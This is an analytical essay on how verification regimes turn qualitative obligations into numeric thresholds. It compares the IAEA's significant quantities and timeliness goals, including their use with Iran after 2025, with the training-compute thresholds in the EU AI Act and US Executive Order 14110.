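# Numeric thresholds as stand-ins for qualitative obligations in verification regimes

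## What numeric thresholds do in a verification regime

A verification regime is the set of rules, measurements and inspections that treaty parties or legal authorities use to check that someone is meeting an obligation. Drafters often write the obligation in words, because the harm they want to prevent (the underlying concern) is hard to reduce to a quantity. Inspectors need something they can measure, so the regime uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the concern. It also sets a threshold, the value of the proxy at which an inspection, a reporting duty, a presumption or a ban begins to apply. For example, kilograms of plutonium are a proxy for the ability to build a bomb, and the amount of computation used to train an AI model is a proxy for what the model can do.

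The nuclear duty is the older of the two. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without such weapons accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard agreement for these inspections dates from the early 1970s and is known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons, other explosive devices or "purposes unknown". The agreement's long list of definitions includes "batch", "enrichment" and "man-year of inspection", but not "timely" or "significant quantity". The drafters used a formula to cap routine inspection, allowing 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, but they left the objective in words. The IAEA's staff later set provisional figures for it and presented them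 to the agency's board in a report for 1977.

Article 51 of the European Union's 2024 *AI Act* combines a qualitative standard with a numeric threshold. It classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the leading models improve. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

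### Kilograms and operations

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction far more readily than the rest, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as high enriched uranium and as direct-use material, meaning that a state could put it into an explosive without enriching it further. Reactors make plutonium, which exists in nature only in traces, by irradiating uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. A significant quantity of a given material is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

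An AI model is a very large collection of numerical values, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step in this process, and training compute is the total number of steps. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In their example, one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At the rated speed, performing 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 chips for a week, or a tenth as many for ten weeks.

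### Why inspectors want a number

The most immediate reason for numeric thresholds is planning. In an account of its safeguards from the early 1980s, the IAEA named four terms that "require quantification" before it could plan inspections or judge its own performance: significant quantities, timely detection, the risk of early detection, and the probability of a false alarm. Inspectors rarely measure everything in a plant, so they draw a random sample. Its size depends on how much material is present, how large a loss they want to notice, how accurate their instruments are, and how often they will tolerate missing a loss or raising a false alarm. The agency aimed for a 90–95% chance of detection and a false alarm rate under 5%.

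An inspectorate can't work out how many inspectors to send until someone decides how much plutonium is significant. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans with one kilogram of plutonium in each, and that opening a can always reveals whether its contents are gone. A state that wants eight kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, has to empty eight cans. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty cans must open 25. If the threshold were four kilograms, they would have to open 44, and if it were one kilogram, 90.

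A numeric threshold also lets a regulator act on something it can observe early. Heim and Koessler favour training compute largely for this reason. Developers can estimate it before they train a model and calculate it easily before they release one. Outsiders, such as cloud computing companies, can verify it without learning trade secrets. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but they are harder to do and can't be run until the model exists.

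Equal treatment matters most where the parties are rivals. The IAEA conceded that the loss of the same eight kilograms might have considerable political repercussions in one state without nuclear weapons and much less significance in another, and that it would hardly matter in a state that already had an arsenal. An inspectorate that adjusted its figure for these differences would have to rank its own members by how far it trusted them, which a common figure avoids. The inspection criteria that the agency developed between 1988 and 1995 also treated states alike. According to the IAEA's glossary, they were based on the premise that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever its particular circumstances. The agency has since moved towards planning inspections for each state as a whole.

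A numeric threshold also makes individual disputes easier to settle, because two governments can weigh the material again instead of arguing indefinitely about whether a loss is "significant". They can still dispute the threshold itself. The IAEA admitted that its parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had entered into the choice. It treated them as guidelines rather than rigid requirements.

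In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which used chip performance and training compute to decide which exports to restrict. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this was easy because no one had settled which harm the numbers were meant to prevent, so no one had to show that the harm had receded. The department might have rescinded the framework for political reasons anyway, but their point holds for any threshold. Whoever sets one should state its purpose in writing, so that its defenders can appeal to that purpose and not only to the number.

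### False negatives and false positives

A proxy can produce false negatives, which are cases of real concern that fall outside the threshold, and false positives, which are harmless cases that fall inside it. In a hypothetical population of 100 AI models, ten are dangerous, and a regulator is choosing among three levels of training compute for the threshold.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | False positives | False negatives |
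|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 |
| Middle | 15 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| High | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one exempts 30 more harmless models but also five more dangerous ones. No threshold in the table avoids both kinds of error. Even the low one misses one dangerous model, perhaps a small one built for a single harmful purpose, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it might also bring in most of the harmless models. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so to reduce both, the regulator needs a better proxy or a second source of information.

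The table also shows which models are dangerous, which a regulator often doesn't know in practice. Developers complain when the threshold wrongly catches their models, but they don't when it wrongly misses them. Nobody routinely examines the models below the threshold, so a threshold that misses many dangerous models can appear to work for years.

What counts as an error depends on the concern behind the threshold, and much of the argument about thresholds is really about that concern. Gupta and Reddie point to the Ukrainian military's use of AI models that have only millions of parameters (adjustable values) and run on modest hardware. If the concern is military use of AI, any threshold aimed at the largest models misses these. If it is large-scale harm from general-purpose models, as it is for Heim and Koessler, such systems were never the target and other rules should deal with them. The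 nuclear case has the same ambiguity. The IAEA noted that a national system against theft may treat quite small amounts of plutonium as significant because the material is so toxic, while international safeguards are meant to detect a government acquiring a bomb. The significant quantity under those safeguards is eight kilograms, so the theft of one kilogram would be an emergency for the police but fall well below it.

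### Four jobs for a number

How serious an error is depends on what happens when a case crosses the threshold. A threshold can trigger duties, set a detection goal for inspectors, create a legal presumption or impose an outright limit.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, report how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Applying these requirements to a harmless model meant some unnecessary testing and paperwork, which was a less serious error than getting no warning about a dangerous model below the threshold. This is a reason to set such a trigger fairly low. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute this way, as an "initial filter" to decide which models need closer scrutiny,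 with lasting safety measures chosen based on what that scrutiny finds. However, Gupta and Reddie observe that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance, while smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot.

The significant quantity, by contrast, guides the inspectors. A state that diverts seven kilograms of plutonium breaks its agreement just as one that diverts eight does, but the figure determines how much inspection effort is needed. The IAEA's glossary describes an inspection goal with two components. The quantity component requires enough work at a plant to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period. The timeliness component requires enough periodic checks to rule out an abrupt diversion of that size during the year. If the figure is too high, a real diversion is more likely to go unnoticed. If it is too low,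 inspectors spend their time on trivial amounts and plant operators lose production. False alarms do less harm than it might seem, because the IAEA used the 5% false-alarm rate only to work out sample sizes and followed up each anomaly to exclude innocent explanations. Wrongful accusations should therefore be far rarer than 5%.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belongs in the systemic-risk class. A developer above the threshold may try to show that its model does not belong there, and the European Commission may decide to add a model that falls below it. An error can therefore be corrected through a procedure that takes some months, provided that both routes work and somebody uses them. If the Commission never looks below the threshold, the presumption becomes a simple trigger that misses any smaller model that belongs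 in the class.

An outright limit leaves no later stage at which to correct an error. The diffusion framework would have set such limits for many countries by assigning quotas of computing power to those that were neither trusted allies nor states facing denial. A false positive under a quota would, for example, stop a university from buying chips for harmless research. A false negative is worse than under the other arrangements, because everything beneath the limit is lawful and the party can cite the number as permission. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects compute for this kind of decision because it is too imperfect a proxy to define when a risky activity may go ahead. That seems right, and it suggests that a limit needs a proxy very close to the harm itself, while a cruder one is enough for a trigger if follow-up takes little effort.

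### Tracking, gaming and ageing

Anyone who sets or judges such a number needs to know how well it tracks the concern behind it, how parties can game it, and how well it works over time.

Quantities of nuclear material track the danger they stand in for more closely than training compute does, because a state cannot build a bomb without enough plutonium or enriched uranium. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that some researchers support compute thresholds if regulators execute them well, some would avoid them altogether, and some would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. One such measure, data on how people use a model after release, can reveal a lot about risk but may be difficult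 to collect.

Gupta and Reddie expect that once a measure becomes a target, parties will game it by meeting the number in ways that weaken its connection to the harm. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is harder to game than most measures, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. They add that this assumes the model's architecture and training algorithm stay the same, which is a significant limitation because developers frequently change both.

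Technical progress can create reasons both to raise a threshold and to lower it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 in under two years, and more and more models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Meanwhile, algorithms become more efficient, so a given capability needs less compute. Models that would once have crossed the threshold can then stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Thresholds for plutonium become outdated more slowly, but the amount needed for a bomb depends on the builder's skill. The IAEA acknowledged that the most sophisticated techniques, which are available to states with nuclear weapons, need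 significantly less material than its figures assume, but it set those cases aside as special.

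## Setting a number from physical estimates in nuclear safeguards

INFCIRC/153 left the IAEA to quantify two terms, "significant" and "timely". In 1975 the agency's Director General set up a panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, whose advice informed the provisional figures in the report for 1977. The agency published a set of values in the first edition of its safeguards glossary in 1980. The uranium values in that edition are still the basis of the agency's inspection goals, according to Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025).

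The figures are based on physical estimates of how much material a state would need for one nuclear explosive and how long it would take to turn that material into metal parts. Neither estimate has a single right answer, because both depend on how skilled and well prepared the state is. Much of the later criticism concerns the agency's assumptions about a state's skill and preparation.

### From "significant" to kilograms

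The agency's figure, the significant quantity (SQ), covers the material a state would need for its first device, including unavoidable losses during conversion and manufacturing. The IAEA's 2022 glossary says the SQ should not be confused with a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions.

The significant quantities (SQs) are larger for indirect-use material, which a state would have to enrich further or irradiate in a reactor before using it in a weapon.

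| Material | Class | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
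| Thorium | Indirect use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Reactors make the isotope uranium-233 from thorium. Depleted uranium is what remains after an enrichment plant has removed some of the uranium-235.

In the last column, the agency counts the whole element for plutonium but only the uranium-235 for enriched uranium, so the total weight of uranium in one SQ depends on the enrichment. At 60% enrichment, each kilogram of uranium contains 0.6 kg of uranium-235, so one SQ is 25 ÷ 0.6, or about 42 kg of uranium. At 90%, which is weapons-grade, it is about 28 kg.

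The values are also plainly rounded. Ten tonnes of natural uranium, at about 0.7% uranium-235, contain some 70 kg of the isotope, not 75. Rounding seems sensible for an estimate this rough, since nobody had the precision to justify a figure such as 8.3 kg.

The glossary's definition mentions the losses but doesn't quantify them, so an outsider can't separate the agency's estimate of what a device needs from its allowance for waste. The agency has a good reason to withhold this breakdown, because a full derivation would help someone build a bomb. But withholding it makes the total harder to defend, since a critic can attack 8 kg as too high and the agency can't easily point to the assumption that justifies it. A regulator whose calculations are less sensitive should publish them.

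### From "timely" to weeks and months

To set a number for "timely", the agency began with conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a device. The estimate assumes the state has prepared everything else in advance, including the plants, tested processes and non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to transport the material to the conversion plant and to assemble the device afterwards.

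The agency then set timeliness goals, which limit the time between a diversion and its detection.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
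| Uranium below 20%; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times come from the 2022 glossary. Pure compounds tend towards the lower end of the second range, and mixtures and scrap towards the upper end. The agency cited the one-month goal for high enriched uranium in a dispute with Iran in 2025. The goals of three months and one year are also long-standing and fit the agency's routine. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes visits to Iran's Bushehr power reactor as quarterly, and the agency verifies a plant's physical inventory once a year.

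In every row the goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished components within ten days, nearly three weeks before the inspectors came back. With low enriched uranium this lead varies more. A state that needed the full twelve months would be caught at about the time it finished, while one that needed only three could finish nine months before it was caught.

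So the goals limit how long a diversion can stay hidden, but they don't ensure that anyone discovers it before the metal parts exist. In partial defence, the agency can point out that its conversion times assume a state that has made every other preparation, which is close to the worst case, and that the state would still have to assemble the device. Seals, cameras and short-notice inspections also make it harder for a state to be sure that a diversion will stay hidden for the whole interval. The glossary describes the purpose as deterrence through "the risk of early detection", and a fair chance of early discovery may deter a state even if it isn't certain. Still, detection that counts as "timely" under these goals may come too late to prevent a weapon.

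The two estimates also assume rather different states. The SQ fits a newcomer that needs a generous amount of material and wastes some of it, while the conversion time fits a state that has built and tested everything else and is waiting only for the material. A patient, well-organised newcomer could match both descriptions. But the agency combined the two assumptions in a single inspection goal, although the first makes the standard more lenient and the second makes it stricter. A regulator who derives several parameters for one rule should write down a single adversary and check each parameter against it.

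### Either side of the 20% line

When uranium crosses the 20% line, the SQ and the timeliness goal both change.

| Enrichment | Uranium-235 in one SQ | Total uranium in one SQ | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 kg | 1,500 kg | One year |
| 19.75% | 75 kg | 380 kg | One year |
| 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg | One month |
| 60% | 25 kg | 42 kg | One month |

Uranium enriched to 19.75% is almost the same material as uranium enriched to 20%. A 125 kg batch contains 24.7 kg of uranium-235 at 19.75% and 25 kg at 20%, a difference of about 300 grams. Yet the agency counts the first batch as a third of an SQ and the second as a whole one, and its goal for detecting a diversion shortens from a year to a month. An operator could hold 375 kg at 19.75% and still have less than one SQ.

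This now matters in practice because several new reactor designs use fuel enriched to just under 20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium. Lyman argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025 that the 20% line understates the risk of such fuel. It is reasonable for the SQ of low enriched uranium to be larger, because a state would have to enrich it further and would lose some uranium-235 in the process. But the agency applies 75 kg at both 5% and 19.75%, although that reason is much weaker at 19.75%, when most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done. If any of this fuel could be used in a weapon without more enrichment, it would be in the wrong class altogether. Even if none of it could, the treatment of uranium just below 20% looks too lenient.

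The agency could replace the sudden change in the SQ at 20% enrichment with a sliding scale. Moving the line to 15% would only create the same problem there, because any line that sorts material into two classes treats similar cases differently. If the SQ instead fell evenly from 75 kg of uranium-235 at 5% enrichment to 25 kg at 20%, it would be about 58 kg at 10% and 26 kg at 19.75%. One SQ at 19.75% would then be about 131 kg of uranium, close to the 125 kg at 20%. These end points are arbitrary, and a real scale would need estimates of how much effort each level of enrichment saves. The timeliness goal could also shorten in steps as enrichment rises.

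Changing the SQ would also be legally easier than moving the 20% line. The 20% definition of high enriched uranium is part of the Model Additional Protocol, the 1997 text on which states base supplementary agreements that give inspectors wider access. But the glossary has no legal status, and the SQs are the agency's own planning values. The agency could therefore plan more inspections for fuel just under 20% without asking any state to accept a new definition.

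The criticism of the 20% line therefore still holds, and the remedy would require fairly few resources as long as few plants handle such fuel. A sliding scale would be a little harder to explain than two fixed values, but that drawback seems small compared with a threefold jump in the SQ and a twelvefold change in the timeliness goal, both at 20%.

### Whether the quantities are too high

The older dispute is about the SQs for direct-use material. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the US Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that the values were much too high even for a state's first device. In 2016 Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko asked in *The Nonproliferation Review* whether it was "time for a closer look" at the values. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure.

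Moore, writing for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes the gap between 4 kg and 8 kg to different assumptions about the adversary. If so, the IAEA needs to justify its choice of adversary, because the department, also a competent authority, assumed a different one and arrived at half the amount for the same metal. The department's figure doesn't show that the IAEA made a mistake. The IAEA's choice was easier to defend in the 1970s, when the relevant knowledge was less widespread.

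Moore's main reply to the critics is that an SQ is a value for planning inspections, and that they are wrong to treat it as the minimum needed for a weapon. In the earlier example of a plutonium store, inspectors open 25 of the 100 one-kilogram cans. Their chance of finding at least one empty can is 91% if the state has emptied eight, 69% if it has emptied four, and 44% if it has emptied two. Inspections planned around 8 kg therefore still have a fair chance of catching smaller diversions.

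The reply is right about how inspectors use the number, but it fits poorly with the agency's own definition. An SQ is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making an explosive "cannot be excluded". That is also true of 100 kg of plutonium, so the definition makes sense only if it refers to the smallest such amount, or something near it. If a state could make a device with 4 kg, then 8 kg is too high by the agency's own wording. The agency could fix this by lowering the number or by changing the definition, for instance to the amount it aims to detect with a stated probability, but it has done neither.

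The other reply concerns money. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and estimates that cutting the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would require it to inspect about twice as often. The estimate is plausible for a plant that separates plutonium at a steady rate, because the plant would produce 4 kg in half the time it takes to produce 8 kg. It is less accurate for a store, where the monthly visits are based on the conversion time, which wouldn't change. Inspectors would have to open 44 cans at each visit instead of 25, and that 76% increase would still be a heavy burden across many sites. At the largest plants, measurement error can exceed even the present SQ, so more visits alone wouldn't achieve the lower goal.

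The agency could lower the significant quantity (SQ) without spending more if it reported a lower probability of detection. A 91% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium and a 69% chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg are two descriptions of the same inspection. If the agency believed that 4 kg was the better physical estimate, it could adopt that figure, admit that its budget allowed only a 69% chance of detection, and let its member states decide whether to pay for more. Keeping the SQ at 8 kg lets it report a detection rate above 90%, which is a more reassuring description of the same work. The budget is a legitimate reason to inspect less, but it isn't evidence about how much plutonium a weapon needs.

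On balance, the critics' case is stronger, and 8 kg looks weak as a physical estimate. They have shown less about how much safety a lower figure would add. That depends on whether the agency would receive the money to act on it, and on whether any state plans to divert just under 8 kg, expecting to go unnoticed. The sampling arithmetic suggests that such a plan would be reckless at a single store, but somewhat less so for a state that took a little from each of several plants, which is one reason to plan inspections across a whole country. Moore concludes only that the system has an arguable "hole", and that the agency should keep evaluating it and adjust the values if the risk of leaving them alone becomes too great.

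### The numbers in use: Iran since 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Until the attacks, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

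The agency's estimate of Iran's enriched uranium therefore dates from 13 June 2025. Most of the stock was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The first two columns below come from the IAEA's report of June 2026, and the last two are calculated from them using the SQs. The agency gives only the upper limit of each enrichment band, so the calculated figures are maximums.

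| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Converting the stock into SQs shows where inspectors should concentrate. The 60% material is about 5% of the stock by weight but roughly two thirds of the SQs. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the other 8 kg, which is about a fifth of one SQ, so any error in that part was small by the agency's own standard. The 184.1 kg in the third row shows the problem with the 20% line. This material was about one and a half SQs with a goal of one month if it was exactly at 20%, but half an SQ with a goal of one year if it was slightly below.

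Public discussion usually converts these figures into numbers of bombs. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that the 60% stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). He added that this didn't mean Iran had such a weapon. His figure is close to the 10.6 SQs in the table, which shows how easily people can read a planning value as a count of weapons. If the agency halved its SQ for high enriched uranium, the same stock would amount to 21 SQs, and headlines might report that Iran's potential arsenal had doubled.

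The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a letter of 30 July 2025 in which the agency reminded Iran that the timeliness goal for detecting the diversion of one SQ of high enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. The agency had by then been without access for 47 days. Because the goal was a number, the agency could say that verification was late without accusing Iran of diverting anything. Otherwise it would have had to argue about the meaning of "timely" with a government whose nuclear plants had just been attacked.

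The timeliness goal did not oblige Iran to let the inspectors back in. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) defines timeliness goals as "performance targets" for the frequency and intensity of the agency's own verification work. Iran's legal duties are to provide reports and allow access, and its objection concerned those duties. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks, and the threat of more, had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency answered that Iran couldn't make its cooperation conditional on an end to the threats, and neither side discussed whether one month was the right interval.

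The goal also gave no measure of how serious the delay had become. In September 2025, after two and a half months, the agency described verification as "overdue". It used "long overdue" in February 2026, after eight months, and again in June 2026, after nearly a year. Once the single deadline had passed, the agency had only adjectives to distinguish a short lapse from a long one. A regime could avoid this by setting further deadlines in advance, such as a special report after three missed intervals and a vote of the governing board after six. In this case the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, about fifteen months after access ended, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

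By Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the 60% stock for seventeen months. That is longer than even the one-year goal for low enriched uranium, and many times the conversion time of one to three weeks for pure compounds of high enriched uranium, the class to which most of this stock belongs. If Iran did divert material in the summer of 2025, it is too late to detect the diversion in time, and inspectors who return will have to reconstruct what happened to the stock. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which means that evidence is missing, not that the agency has found diversion. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at a board meeting on 19 November to readmit the inspectors and accused it of "stonewalling".

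The November report singled out an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the agency in June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant for the first time on 13 June, the day the attacks began, and have never seen it. The Times of Israel reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has no inventory there to convert into SQs, and no previous inspection from which to count a month.

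## Setting a number from past models in AI law

Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the main dispute about the significant quantity is whether it should be eight kilograms or four. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most advanced models, concedes that no rigorous method can tell in advance whether a planned model will have dangerous capabilities. No general-purpose model appeared to have them at the time, so regulators had no dangerous model on which to base a threshold. They had rough estimates of the compute used to train existing models. The United States set its threshold above all of those models, while the European Union set one that a few of them had already passed.

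### 10^26 in the United States

Some of the early calls for a compute threshold came from AI companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) cites two from May 2023. OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

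*Frontier AI Regulation* used 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. A regulator could treat any broadly capable model above it as potentially dangerous, or exempt every model below it so that small and academic developers would know the rules didn't apply to them. The paper's reasons were that such a threshold is simple and objective, that developers can tell in advance which side of it a model will fall on, and that anyone who can pay for that much computing can also pay to comply. The first two reasons would support 10^24 equally well. Only the third bears on the choice of 10^26, which the paper estimated would cost nearly $100 million or more.

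President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The current text of *Frontier AI Regulation* dates from a week later, so we can't tell from it whether the White House took the figure from the paper. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gives no reason for the number and uses it as a stopgap. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting the defence, energy and intelligence authorities. Until the Secretary had defined those conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

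The cluster threshold complements the general threshold because the government would hear about any cluster fast enough to train a reportable model in weeks. A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training, it would need about a month.

The order also used 10^26 in a separate rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies, to identify models that might help with malicious cyber activity. Two different dangers are unlikely to begin at the same power of ten, so the drafters probably wanted a convenient round number.

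The order doesn't give the reasoning for its threshold, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it was meant for future models and that no publicly known model had reached it. In *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by KSL, people who wrote such rules called them an imperfect way to separate the best existing models from the next generation. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023, took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), so the US threshold was four to five times as high. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler report, the leading developers would close a gap of that size in about 13 months.

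*Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the US figure "arbitrary", which is only partly fair. The drafters could have chosen 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 with much the same result, but they had a reason to put the line above every existing model. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, gave that reason when he defended the same number in his own bill. KSL quotes him as saying that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that a line at 10^26 excluded models known to be unable to cause critical harm. His argument depends on the quality of those tests. It also assumes that a new model trained with the same compute will be no more capable than the old ones, which becomes less true as algorithms improve.

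*Frontier AI Regulation* considers applying Wiener's argument directly, without a compute figure. The regulator would name the most capable models that tests had shown to be safe, and cover only models likely to outperform them. The rule would update automatically as more models passed the tests. But the regulator would have to predict, before a model was trained, whether a better algorithm would let it beat the reference model with less compute, and the details needed for that prediction are often trade secrets. A fixed compute threshold doesn't require this prediction because it depends only on the amount of compute used.

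The biological threshold had less support. One model already appeared to exceed it when the order was new. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many more developers. Heim and Koessler add that research linking compute to capability is scarce in this field, and they are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense there.

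President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His own order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, directs agencies to use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify models of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that review under this order is voluntary and that the order itself doesn't define a "covered frontier model". A test of cyber skill is more directly related to the harm than a count of operations, but developers can't use it before training to find out whether the rules will apply.

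### 10^25 in the European Union

The European Commission explains briefly, in its published answers to common questions, that the threshold is there "to capture the most advanced models", meaning those that match or exceed the best so far. It adds that only a handful of companies develop such models. By July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and Heim and Koessler list GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra among those that had passed it by outside estimates.

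Existing models fell on both sides of the 10^25 threshold, so its exact position mattered more than the American threshold's. *Data-Centric AI Governance* puts Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 70B at 6.3 × 10^24. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 would have included Llama 3 70B, and one of 3 × 10^25 would have excluded GPT-4. Nothing in the Commission's explanation favours 10^25 over either alternative, apart from its being a power of ten.

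Heim and Koessler distinguish the two levels by the kind of ignorance each addresses. A threshold above the frontier covers the few models most likely to have capabilities that nobody has seen, since they would be larger than any yet trained. A threshold at the frontier also covers models whose developers have tested them and reported nothing dangerous, which is useful if a government wants to verify those reports. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier, which would give a large "margin of safety" but burden many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

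The Commission estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros or dollars. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, arrived at a lower figure from the price of renting chips. His calculation assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, rated at about 2,000 trillion operations a second in a low-precision format, running at 40% efficiency:

- Each chip performs 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour.
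- Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 3.47 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, that costs $6.9 million.
- Adding half again for bugs and failed runs brings the total to about $10.4 million.

The same steps give $104 million for 10^26. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run by early 2024, but many had spent more than $10 million, and Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an AI developer that the Act affects, but anyone can check his arithmetic. Heim and Koessler assume slightly cheaper chips and no failed runs, and get $7 million for 10^25. Neither estimate includes the costs of staff or earlier experiments, which may explain part of the gap with the Commission's figure.

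The cost also falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. On that trend, Clark's $10.4 million would have fallen to roughly $4 million by the end of 2026. Ordinary companies can gradually afford to reach a threshold that was chosen to cover a handful of rich ones.

The EU uses a lower number to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The Act gives no figure, so the Commission supplied one in guidelines of July 2025. According to EUbusiness, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

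PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that Commission experts compared the number with eight example models, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The draft figure would have covered all eight on compute alone. The final figure excludes at least the smallest, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. Like the higher thresholds, this one is based on a comparison with existing models, but here the Commission identified the models it used.

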